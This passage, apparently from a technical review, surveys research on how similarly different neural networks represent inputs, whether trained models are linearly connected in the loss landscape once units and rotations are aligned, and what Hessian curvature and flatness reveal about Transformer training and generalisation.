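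Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to a change in scale. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 images but the closest 0.001% of a million, so the same $k$ tests much finer distinctions in a larger collection. In their own measurements, the median overlap of vision and language models at $k = 10$ fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The chance level fell faster, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose from just over twice chance to about 14 times chance. When they kept $k$ at the same share of the collection, the results for $k = 10$ and $k = 100$ were within 4% of each other.

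This explains the numbers and is consistent with calling the shared structure coarse, because the models agree better on broad groups than on the closest matches. But among copies of Pythia with 410 million parameters that differ only in their random seed, the overlap hardly changed with the size of the collection.

Another objection is that the Aristotelian hypothesis confuses two differences between CKA and neighbour overlap: CKA covers long distances, and it also compares their lengths. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a measure based on minimum spanning trees. This kind of tree connects all the inputs with the smallest possible total length of links. The measure is the share of links that two models' trees have in common, regardless of length.

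A second version also requires similar lengths. Each shared link counts as

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde{D} - \log \tilde{D}'|}{t}\right),$$

where $\tilde{D}$ and $\tilde{D}'$ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and $t$ sets the tolerance. A link that is 10% longer in one model counts 0.91 at $t = 1$ and almost nothing at $t = 0.01$. After calibration, the overlap of the trees still tended to rise with capability, as neighbour overlap did. For both measures, the rise flattened as the researchers demanded closer agreement on length. They conclude that models converge on which inputs belong together, at long range as well as locally, and much less on the distances.

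The long-range part of this conclusion is doubtful. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, since swapping a longer link from that input for this one would make the tree shorter. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two models' trees shared. The other shared links were more numerous than chance would predict, but it isn't clear that their number increases with model size.

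### The lattice hypothesis

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies seem to conflict because they apply criteria of different strength. If all distances match between two models, so does the order of the distances, and therefore every neighbourhood and every spanning tree. The reverse doesn't hold, since squaring every distance in one model leaves all neighbourhoods and trees intact but can change CKA. Neighbourhoods and trees don't determine each other. The criteria thus form a lattice, an ordering in which some pairs can't be ranked but every pair has a common stronger criterion and a common weaker one. Under the Lattice Representation Hypothesis, the criteria that two models meet describe what they share.

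The Platonic claim is about agreement on all distances, which is the strongest criterion. The best evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest criteria, so the evidence doesn't establish the claim. According to Shi and colleagues, the calibrated CKA results don't refute the claim either, because calibrating the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend.

The highest score and the highest baseline may come from different pairs of layers, which can distort the comparison. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.5 and its highest baseline is 0.2, which gives a calibrated score of about 0.38. A larger model's best score is 0.6, but another pair of layers has a baseline of 0.4, so its calibrated score is about 0.33. The larger model appears less similar, even if the baseline of its best pair is still 0.2.

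In their experiments, calibrating the best score changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA, from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ and from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia. Pythia was the only family in which the raw score grew faster than the highest baseline. When they compared fixed middle or final layers instead, the CKA trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

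The question remains open because the trends at fixed layers are also fragile. The LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, normalising the activations differently changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. The two groups also disagree about the version of CKA with a built-in correction for chance. Calibrating it eliminated the trend for Gröger and colleagues but changed it by at most 0.06 for Shi and colleagues, who followed each family separately instead of pooling them.

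Agreement between runs may also depend on ordinary training settings, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. Shi and colleagues trained small linear networks to reproduce their inputs. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on distances or neighbours at any finite amount of data. Adding weight decay made agreement reliable from about 4,000 examples. This fits Braun and colleagues' proof that solutions with the smallest weights share one pattern of similarities. Nonlinear image networks only partly followed the theory, and with enough data they agreed on neighbours even without weight decay.

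### Sixteen language models on reasoning problems

Most of these comparisons pair a vision model with a language model. Usama and Chang, in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked instead whether language models that represent a problem similarly also reason about it similarly. They tested 16 models from eight families on 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Their main results compare the 91 pairs formed by the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using activations at the last token of the prompt.

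The models' representations were more similar on hard problems than on easy ones. CKA averaged 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. If models converged because they represented reality correctly, we would expect more similarity on the problems that more of them solved. Usama and Chang suggest that attention spreads more evenly over the prompt on hard problems, so every model averages over the same words. Attention was more diffuse on harder problems in all six models they checked, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.48, but they did not alter the attention to test whether it causes the similarity.

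Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The paper suggests that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, but it acknowledges that this explanation came after the result. For common sense, the difference between hard and easy problems was only 0.007, so the pattern is clear in two of the four subjects, science (0.110) and misconceptions (0.084).

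They also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA fell from 0.875 before this point to 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs.

Next they trained a probe on one model to predict that model's success, and applied it to another. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% for a probe trained on shuffled labels and 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. The shared signal therefore adds about three percentage points over that guess. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed 1.5% of answers, but this test used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved. On a larger set, it changed 5.5%.

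Usama and Chang infer that models share information about correctness without using it. A simpler explanation is that the probe was too weak to identify much information to remove. It is also unclear why a model would use an estimate of its own success to choose an answer, so even a strong probe for correctness would reveal little about how models reason.

### What CKA on 200 inputs can support

Usama and Chang report no shuffled baseline for CKA, and with about 200 inputs per group that baseline could be very high or very low. For isotropic activations in 4,000 dimensions, it would be about 0.95, higher than either of the scores they found. If ten components shared all the variance, it would be about 0.05. A CKA of 0.897 therefore doesn't show by itself that the models are very similar.

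The difference between hard and easy problems is better supported. The two groups are close enough in size that, in the isotropic case, the size difference would shift the baseline by only 0.005. In four models without instruction tuning, the easy group was smaller (100 problems against 173), which should have raised its score, but it still scored lower (0.827 against 0.962). However, the baseline also depends on how the activations spread out. A difference of about 13 in the participation ratio between the groups would shift it by as much as the reported gap.

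Neighbour overlap avoids this problem, and was 0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones. The paper gives both $k = 5$ and $k = 10$, but overlap by chance is at most 0.05 for either value. So the models' representations probably are more similar on the problems the models fail, at least in which problems they place near each other.

The split by stage is harder to assess. An inflated baseline can't explain a score as low as 0.274, but it may account for part of the 0.875 before the split. The low score could also come from a few outlying inputs or a stretched direction. Another analysis of the same models gave deep layers a score of 0.917, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The neighbour-overlap checks covered the comparison by difficulty but not the split by stage.

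On the 800 problems, untrained models were more similar to each other than trained ones were, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Their neighbour overlap was also higher, at 0.592 against 0.435. Chance overlap is near 0.01, so width alone doesn't explain the similarity. Prompts that share many words probably produce similar activations even in a random network. Usama and Chang conclude that training drives models apart from a common starting point, and that much of their similarity comes from the architecture.

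They also argue that the remaining similarity doesn't come from how models split text into tokens, because CKA was 0.000 at the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. But by the formula for the baseline, even unrelated activations for 800 inputs would average a CKA of at least 0.001. The zero more likely arose because every prompt ended in the same token, so the activations at that layer did not vary. A shuffled baseline for each group of problems and each stage would settle several of these questions, and Gröger and colleagues report that computing one for every pair of layers in two models takes a few seconds.

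## Whether two solutions are connected in the loss landscape

Two trained models of the same design are two points in the space of all possible weights, and researchers can compute the loss anywhere on the straight line between them. The models are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the whole line, and separated by a loss barrier if it rises. Barriers partly sorted the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues by the rules the models had learned, but a barrier can also lie between two models that compute exactly the same function.

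### Measuring a loss barrier

Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the weights of the two models. Each point on the line between them is a new network with the weights

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

This averages the weights one by one, which is very different from averaging the two models' predictions. The loss barrier is the largest rise above the interpolated loss of the two ends:

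$$B(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_{\alpha}\Big[L(\theta_\alpha) - \big((1-\alpha)L(\theta_A) + \alpha L(\theta_B)\big)\Big].$$

If the two models have losses of 0.40 and 0.50 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 0.95, the rise at the midpoint is 0.50 above their average loss of 0.45.

Researchers have known since 2018 that curved paths of low loss usually connect even independently trained networks. But according to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight paths of low loss typically exist only if the two models shared the early part of their training or the units of one have first been rearranged.

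### Why the units must be matched

A network with two hidden units shows why the rearrangement matters. Let $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ be $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and let the network compute

$$f(x) = a_1\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1 x) + a_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_2 x).$$

With $w_1 = a_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = a_2 = -1$, the first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones, so $f(x) = x$. Swapping the units gives $w_1 = a_1 = -1$ and $w_2 = a_2 = 1$, which computes the same function. But halfway between these two settings every weight is 0, and so is the output. At a general point on the line, the network computes $(1-2\alpha)^2 x$. If the inputs are 1 and −1 and the loss is the squared error, both ends have a loss of 0 and the barrier is 1.

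This barrier comes entirely from the numbering of the units. Nothing makes two training runs number their units alike, so a barrier between them means little until their units are matched. Trying every ordering is impossible because the number of orderings of 512 units has over a thousand digits.

The best-known matching method comes from *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022). *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method is based on the idea that units with similar incoming and outgoing weights probably do similar work. The method multiplies each weight of one model by the corresponding weight of the other, adds up the products, and searches for the ordering of units that gives the largest sum. In the example, swapping the units back raises the sum from −4 to 4 and removes the barrier. In a deep network,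 the best ordering of one layer depends on the ordering of its neighbours, so the method reorders one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats. A variant matches units by their activations on the same inputs.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that independently trained networks all lie in one basin, a region of low loss without barriers, once their neurons are reordered in the right way. Most of the evidence for this came from image classifiers.

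### Two groups of BERT models

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found large barriers among the 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues, which were all fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. This was unexpected, because earlier work on images had found no large barriers between models fine-tuned this way. Such models start with their units in the same order, so they should need no matching. When Juneja and colleagues ran a matching algorithm on the attention heads, it left the units in their original order.

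They first took the five models with the best accuracy on the HANS sentences where word overlap misleads, and the five with the worst. They then measured the loss on 512 ordinary MNLI examples along the lines between these models' weights. The five best were well connected to one another, and so were the five worst, but barriers lay between the two groups. These barriers appeared even though all the models do about equally well on ordinary examples.

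To sort all 100 models, they used a stricter measure than the barrier. The convexity gap is the highest barrier on any segment of the line. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. It never rises above the ends, so the barrier is 0, but the segment between the two dips has a barrier of 0.2, which makes the convexity gap 0.2. Juneja and colleagues computed the gap for every pair and let an algorithm divide the models into two clusters. They did the same for BERT models trained to recognise duplicate questions (QQP) and to judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA):

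| Training task | Measure (higher is better) | Ordinary test: larger cluster | Ordinary test: smaller cluster | Unfamiliar test: larger cluster | Unfamiliar test: smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On MNLI, none of the 12 models in the smaller cluster scored above about 16% on the misleading sentences. Membership in the larger cluster was a weaker guide to accuracy, which had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points there. Each model's position relative to the two clusters still correlated with its accuracy on these sentences. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.65 when the researchers measured the loss on only 256 examples, and it was stronger with 512. It fell to 0.49 when they used the ordinary barrier instead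 of the convexity gap. The curvature of the loss around a single model was a much poorer predictor.

The other two tasks provide weaker evidence. The QQP clusters differ by only 0.012 on the unfamiliar test and separate the models more clearly by ordinary score. The smaller CoLA cluster contains only one of the 48 models, the one that did best on the unfamiliar sentences.

Models in the larger MNLI cluster also use a shortcut: they tend to assume that a sentence implies any clause or phrase inside it. For example, they would infer "The doctor slept" from "If the doctor slept, the lawyer left". Models in the smaller cluster make this mistake less often, probably because they treat a sentence as an unordered set of words and do not recognise its parts. The loss landscape therefore separates two imperfect strategies, one of which is sensitive to syntax.

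Fine-tuning for longer would probably not bring the two groups together. As training continued, QQP models near the boundary between the clusters sometimes drifted towards the larger one, but models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre.

The distance between two models' weights is a simpler measurement than the convexity gap and worked almost as well. It also produced clear clusters that predicted accuracy on HANS. The basins may push models apart, or distance itself may matter, with the barriers following from it. Juneja and colleagues found that as the convexity gap grew, distance rose more steeply within clusters than between them, which is some evidence that distance isn't the whole explanation.

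The clusters also depend on how the models are trained. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies did much better on the misleading sentences and formed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as large as those between the BERT models. In BERT, training the classifier alone before the rest of the network also removed most of the clustering.

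### Where in the network the groups differ

A barrier depends on all the weights together, so it doesn't show which layers cause it. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for these layers in the ten best and ten worst of the same BERT models. They stitched the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. They left out the trained map that usually connects the two parts, because models fine-tuned from the same weights should still use the same units for the same things.

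They stitched all 190 pairs and measured accuracy on MNLI. Joining two models in the early layers barely reduced accuracy, whichever groups they came from. Joining them after more than three quarters of the layers reduced accuracy significantly for pairs from different groups and hardly at all for pairs from the same group. CKA on MNLI sentences also distinguished pairs within a group from pairs between groups only in these late layers.

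Brown and colleagues conclude that all the models build the same useful features in their earlier layers and that only the final layers determine which strategy a model uses. The stitching result supports the first claim well, because the upper layers of a model from one group can use the output of the lower layers of a model from the other. It supports the second claim less directly, because they report the stitched models' accuracy on MNLI but not on HANS. A decisive test would put the upper layers of a good model on the lower layers of a bad one and check whether the combined model still confuses who visited whom. They also chose the groups by their HANS scores, so they did not test whether stitching or CKA could identify the groups without those scores, as the convexity gap did.

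### Connecting language models trained from scratch

When two models start from different initial weights, reordering their units is often not enough to connect them. Theus and colleagues trained two small six-layer GPT-2 models and measured a loss barrier of 4.35 between them. Matching the units by their activations lowered it only to 4.04.

The remaining barrier could mean that the two models work differently, but Transformers also have many more symmetries than the ordering of their units. Each layer reads a vector at every token position and adds its own result to it. Before reading, the network normalises the vector, which in the simplest version means dividing it by its length. A rotation $O$ doesn't change the length, so

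$$\mathrm{norm}(xO)\,O^\top W = \mathrm{norm}(x)\,W.$$

One can therefore rotate the outputs of all the layers and undo the rotation in the weights $W$ that take them as input, without changing the model's final output. GPT-2's normalisation has extra steps, but one can fold them into the neighbouring weights.

An attention head's weights can also change without changing what the head computes. A head compares two positions using the product $W_Q W_K^\top$ of two weight matrices. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_Q$ by $W_Q M$ and $W_K$ by $W_K M^{-\top}$ leaves this product the same. Averaging the weights of two heads that differ only in this way can still ruin the computation.

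Theus and colleagues searched for the rotation and reorderings that give the lowest loss near the midpoint of the line. Rotating and reordering in this way doesn't change what either model computes. They began with a version of weight matching that includes the rotation, which lowered the barrier from 4.35 to 1.57. They then adjusted the alignment by gradient descent, which lowered the barrier to 0.41. Gradient descent hardly changed the reorderings and made only small corrections to the rotation. A barrier of 0.41 multiplies the perplexity by about 1.5, while the original barrier multiplies it by about 77. The abstract mentions zero-loss paths for both image models and GPT-2, but the barrier reached zero only for the image models.

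In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) applied this approach to larger models. They transformed both models instead of one, and included the matrices $M$ in the search. On Wikipedia text, the barriers between independently trained Pythia models were:

| Pythia parameters | No alignment | Weight matching | Theus and colleagues' search | Li and Shen's search |
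|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Li and Shen call the barrier of 0.18 near zero, though it raises perplexity by about 20%. They report that the barrier stays low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters but is much higher for OLMo-7B, a model of similar size from another family. They suggest differences in data, initial weights or training may explain this.

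Li and Shen prove that transforming both models makes no new alignments possible, because any such pair of changes is equivalent to changing only one model. Yet transforming both lowered the barrier for the 160-million-parameter model from 0.27 to 0.18, so the search that transformed only one had missed a better alignment. A measured barrier is therefore only an upper limit on the lowest possible barrier, and the high value for OLMo could come from the models or from the search failing to find a better alignment.

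### Solutions found by different optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a change in the weights. AdamW, the usual choice, scales the change for each weight separately. Muon, introduced in 2024, works on whole matrices and makes the change about equally strong in all directions. Weight matrices trained with AdamW stretch a few directions far more than the rest, while those trained with Muon stretch directions more evenly.

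Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, asked whether these solutions are connected. They trained GPT-2 models with about 30 and 50 million parameters on five collections of text, and aligned pairs of them using Theus and colleagues' method. Straight lines between models from the same optimiser had barriers of 0.18 to 0.45. They then allowed the path one bend, and trained the weights at the bend to keep the loss low along both segments. This reduced the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06.

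A path with a bend also connected a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon. In the example Zhang and colleagues show, the loss was 3.51 at the AdamW end and 3.48 at the Muon end, and never went above 3.55 between them, a barrier of about 0.06. The weights changed steadily along the path, as measured by the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values (its stretching factors) divided by the square of the largest one. The stable rank is 1.02 for a matrix with factors 10, 1 and 1, and 3 for a matrix with three equal factors. In the layer they examined, it rose from 60.6 to 139.9 along the path. It stayed roughly constant on paths between two models trained with the same optimiser.

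A bent path is weaker evidence of similarity than a straight one, because the bend is a third trained model that connects well to both ends. The different stretching factors don't show that the models use different algorithms, since they describe the weights, not what a model does with an input.

Zhang and colleagues prove that AdamW and Muon can favour solutions in separate regions of zero loss when training a network with only two hidden units. On the dataset they construct, every path between the regions, even a curved one, passes through a loss of at least one half. In sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, by contrast, all solutions of zero loss form one connected set. Neither proof covers deep Transformers.

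### From barriers to mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) make the clearest argument that barriers reveal different mechanisms. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance intact. In one experiment, they added a small box to each photograph and used its position to indicate what the photograph showed. Models trained on these pictures relied on the box, while models trained without it ignored it. Curved paths of low loss connected the two kinds of model, but straight ones did not, even after the researchers matched the units.

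They conjecture that two models must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight path of low loss connects them, after allowing for symmetries. They prove this for a simplified case with one hidden layer and test it by fine-tuning image models on pictures without the box. At low and medium learning rates, most fine-tuned models stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. At high learning rates, a loss barrier appeared between the fine-tuned models and the original, and the fine-tuned models stopped relying on the box.

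They also turned the conjecture into a training method, which pushes the model across a barrier and rewards it for representing pictures similarly with and without the box. In one comparison, ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that was right on 75.7% of pictures without a box but only 23.6% of pictures with the box in a random position. The new method gave 74.1% and 73.4%, respectively. The reward for similar representations contributed to the improvement, so crossing the barrier doesn't explain all of it.

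For language models, the main difficulty is allowing for symmetries. The two-unit network has a barrier without any difference in mechanism, and nobody can yet be sure of having found the best alignment between Transformers. The barrier of 0.41 that remained between the two GPT-2 models could therefore reflect different mechanisms or an incomplete search. The fine-tuned BERT models largely avoid this problem because they share a starting point, so their barriers are easier to interpret. But the RoBERTa models also share a starting point, and they had barriers of similar size without clear clusters. They may differ in some way that HANS doesn't test, but if any difference on any input counts as a difference in mechanism, the conjecture becomes almost impossible to refute, because two training runs almost always differ somewhere.

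Two models with no barrier between them can still use different mechanisms, even when both are simple linear models. Let $x_1$ be the number of a sentence's subject and $x_2$ the number of the nearest noun, with 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and let a model predict the verb from $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Suppose the two nouns always agree in number in the training data. A model with weights $(1, 0)$ follows the subject, and one with weights $(0, 1)$ follows the nearest noun. Along the straight path between them, the weights always add up to 1, so every model on the path predicts every training verb correctly and the barrier is 0. But after "the keys to the cabinet", the first model predicts a plural verb and the second a singular one. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such cases, and suggest that the two mechanisms must be about equally complex for a straight path to connect them.

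Something similar may happen in larger networks. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) attributes linear connectivity to the two models' computations running almost independently inside the merged network. If so, a low barrier could simply mean that the averaged weights can hold both mechanisms.

Behaviour can also change along a path while the loss on ordinary inputs stays low. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between BERT models from the two groups on which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant while the loss on the misleading sentences rose to a peak. Lubana and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of connection, which requires the loss to stay low on altered inputs too. The two verb models would fail this test, but only if the altered inputs included a sentence with disagreeing nouns.

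## What the shape of the loss around a solution reveals

A loss barrier is a property of two models, and between Transformers its value depends on how well researchers have matched their units. Researchers can also study a single solution, without any matching, by changing its weights slightly and recording how much the loss rises. Older measures describe the curvature of the loss. A newer one, the local learning coefficient, describes how quickly the volume of nearby weights with loss below a threshold shrinks as the threshold is lowered.

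### Curvature and the Hessian

Suppose a network has two weights and its loss near a minimum is $L = 50w_1^2 + \tfrac12 w_2^2$. Moving $w_1$ by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while moving $w_2$ by 0.1 raises it by only 0.005. The Hessian is the matrix $H$ of all second derivatives, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 L / \partial w_i \partial w_j$. In this example it has 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a small change $\delta$ around a minimum $w^*$,

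$$L(w^* + \delta) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta.$$

The eigenvalues of $H$ are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. A minimum is flat if its eigenvalues are small and sharp if they are large. Researchers usually summarise the eigenvalues by the largest one, which is the curvature in the sharpest direction, or by their sum, the trace. Adding independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 \sigma^2\, \mathrm{Tr}(H)$ on average, so the trace measures how sensitive a model is to random changes in its weights. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers estimate these summaries without computing the whole matrix.

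Curvature also limits how fast a network can learn. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights downhill by the learning rate $\eta$ times the slope. Along a direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta h$, so the distance grows if $\eta$ exceeds $2/h$. In the example, $\eta$ must stay below 0.02, so each step removes less than 2% of the distance along the flat direction.

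*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces the interest in flat minima to a 1990s argument based on description length. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely change the loss, so one can write the weights with fewer digits. If models with shorter descriptions generalise better, models at flat minima should too.

### Language models with equal loss and different flatness

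In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether flatness can distinguish between language models with the same loss. They generated artificial text, for example from a random grammar, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach (3.196 for the grammar). They trained Transformers to fill in masked words until their loss was close to this minimum. They then tested how well the models' representations revealed hidden properties of a sentence, such as a symbol at a certain place in its grammatical tree.

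Two Transformers with 235 million parameters both had a loss of 3.20. The one with ordinary training reached 55.7% accuracy on such a task, and the trace of its Hessian was 8.0. The other, which had been trained with an extra objective meant to make its representations less useful without raising the loss, reached 50.2%, with a trace of 19.3. As ordinary models increased in size at almost equal loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and linear probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. Continuing to train after the loss had stopped improving also lowered the trace and raised accuracy, both in a Transformer and in an LSTM trained on a simpler artificial language.

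Liu and colleagues also considered a lookup table that represents each sentence by the exact probabilities of the missing word. This table has the lowest possible loss, but on one task a linear probe reached only 71.2% using these probabilities, compared with 89.9% using the representations of an ordinary Transformer.

They explain why training finds flat solutions by noting that even a perfect model can't predict every word, so each batch of examples keeps pushing its weights in a slightly different direction. At a minimum of the loss, the covariance of these pushes equals the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. They prove that this noise makes the weights drift along a connected set of minima towards those where the Hessian has a smaller trace, which means the loss is flatter. The proof covers stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in the limit of very small steps. SGD applies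 one learning rate to all weights, whereas AdamW, which they used to train their own models, adapts the step size for each weight.

They also prove that, for a one-layer Transformer trained on bracket sequences, the flattest solution counts opening and closing brackets, while other solutions fit the same sequences with random features. Because the flattest solution has learned these counts, it transfers to counting brackets in sequences that break the rules of the language.

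These experiments compare trained models. They show that flatness can provide information that the loss doesn't, but not that flatness improves representations. For instance, the extra objective may have independently raised the trace and damaged the representations. The text was also artificial, which let the models get much closer to the lowest possible loss than was feasible with real text.

### Rescaling changes sharpness but not the function

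Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected to comparing models by their sharpness. A network with one hidden unit, $f(x) = a\,\mathrm{relu}(wx)$, trained to output 1 for the input 1, has loss $(aw-1)^2$ when $w$ is positive. The weights $w = a = 1$ solve the task, and so do $w = 10$ and $a = 0.1$. Both settings compute the same function, so they generalise equally well. But the trace of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, is $2(a^2 + w^2)$ at a solution, which is 4 for the first setting and about 200 for the second.

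Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling of this kind can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't help, because every minimum of such a network is equally flat by this measure. In the example, the region is an infinitely long strip along the curve $aw = 1$, and its area is infinite.

One reply is to build a measure that rescaling doesn't change, as *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) does. But according to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), a measure can stay the same under one kind of rescaling and change when neurons are rescaled individually, and the general problem was still unsolved.

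Another reply is that training doesn't choose an arbitrary scale. The objection proves that sharp solutions that generalise well exist, not that ordinary training finds them. Rescaling is also unlikely to explain the results of Liu and colleagues. A linear probe can largely compensate for the scale of individual units, so if the trace reflected only that scale, there would be no obvious reason for it to track the probe's accuracy.

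Even without rescaling, flatness is not a reliable sign of generalisation. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found three cases in two-layer networks, depending on the data and the architecture. In the first, flatness provably implies generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and algorithms that seek flat solutions also fail to generalise. In the third, some of the flattest solutions still generalise badly, but the algorithms generalise well, so something other than flatness must explain their success.

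### Curvature in Transformers and convolutional networks

SGD trains convolutional networks, a common design for images, about as well as Adam, which, like AdamW, scales each weight's step separately. But SGD does much worse than Adam on Transformers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked for the reason in the Hessian in *Why Transformers Need Adam* (2024). The eigenvalues of the whole matrix had similar distributions in both kinds of network. But when they examined each block of weights separately, such as the embedding or the query matrix of an attention layer, they found that the distributions were similar across the blocks of a convolutional network and very different across those of a Transformer.

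| Network | Average distance between the blocks' distributions |
|---|---|
| Two convolutional image networks | about 0.1 each |
| GPT-2 after pretraining | 18.8 |
| MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention | 34.9 |
| BERT | 53.4 |
| GPT-2 | 83.2 |
| ViT-base, an image Transformer | 286.4 |

These values are Jensen–Shannon distances, which normally cannot exceed 1, so they must be on some other scale and are safest to read as a ranking. Text isn't the cause of the difference, since ViT-base and the convolutional networks learned from the same images. Attention isn't necessary either, because MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, also has dissimilar blocks, and SGD also lags behind Adam on it. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled the layers of a small network to make its blocks less alike, SGD fell further behind the more they did so. Sensitivity to scale makes sharpness a poor guide to generalisation,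 but it is useful here because SGD is sensitive to scale in the same way.

If one block of the Hessian has curvatures 1 and 2 and another has curvatures 1,000 and 2,000, a single learning rate must be small enough for the curvature of 2,000, which makes progress very slow along the curvature of 1. With a separate rate for each block, the curvatures that share a rate differ only by a factor of two. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) states this for quadratic losses in terms of the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue. The number of steps that gradient descent needs grows at least in proportion to the condition number of the whole Hessian (2,000 here). For Adam, it grows with the largest condition number of any block (2 here), apart from logarithmic factors. The analysis assumes that the Hessian consists mainly of separate blocks, which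 the paper does not verify for convolutional networks.

Most of the values in the table were measured on untrained networks, so they compare the landscapes in which different architectures start to learn, not the solutions they find. Training seems to reduce the differences between blocks, since the value for pretrained GPT-2 is lower. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned this model, SGD was slower than Adam but reached a similar loss. They don't claim that differences between blocks are the only reason for SGD's difficulties. They also didn't test recurrent networks or state space models, and they mention Mamba only as a model for which the measurement could help to choose an optimiser.

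### How curvature changes during pretraining

In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured curvature while training Transformers with 93 and 170 million parameters on web text. The largest eigenvalues were very high after the first update, then fell steeply. Earlier studies of smaller networks had often found that the loss instead became sharper at first. The fall explains why engineers start with a low learning rate and raise it gradually. While the landscape is still sharp, a high rate exceeds the limit of $2/h$, and the loss jumps or stops improving.

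Later in training, the batch size (the amount of text used for each update) made the main difference. After the same number of updates, models trained with small batches lay in wider basins, and models trained with large batches had a lower loss. For a simplified version of training, Zhou and colleagues prove that the weights are most likely to settle in the basin with the lowest value of

$$F = L(\theta^*) + \frac{\tau}{2} \log \det H(\theta^*),$$

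where the noise level $\tau$ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Suppose one basin has a loss 0.02 lower than another, but its $\log \det H$ is higher by 10. At $\tau = 0.001$ the penalty for sharpness is 0.005 and the first basin wins. At $\tau = 0.01$ the penalty is 0.05 and the second wins.

The experiments support this role for the noise level. Multiplying the batch size by 16, dividing the learning rate by 16, or doing both by a factor of 4 led to almost the same loss curve.

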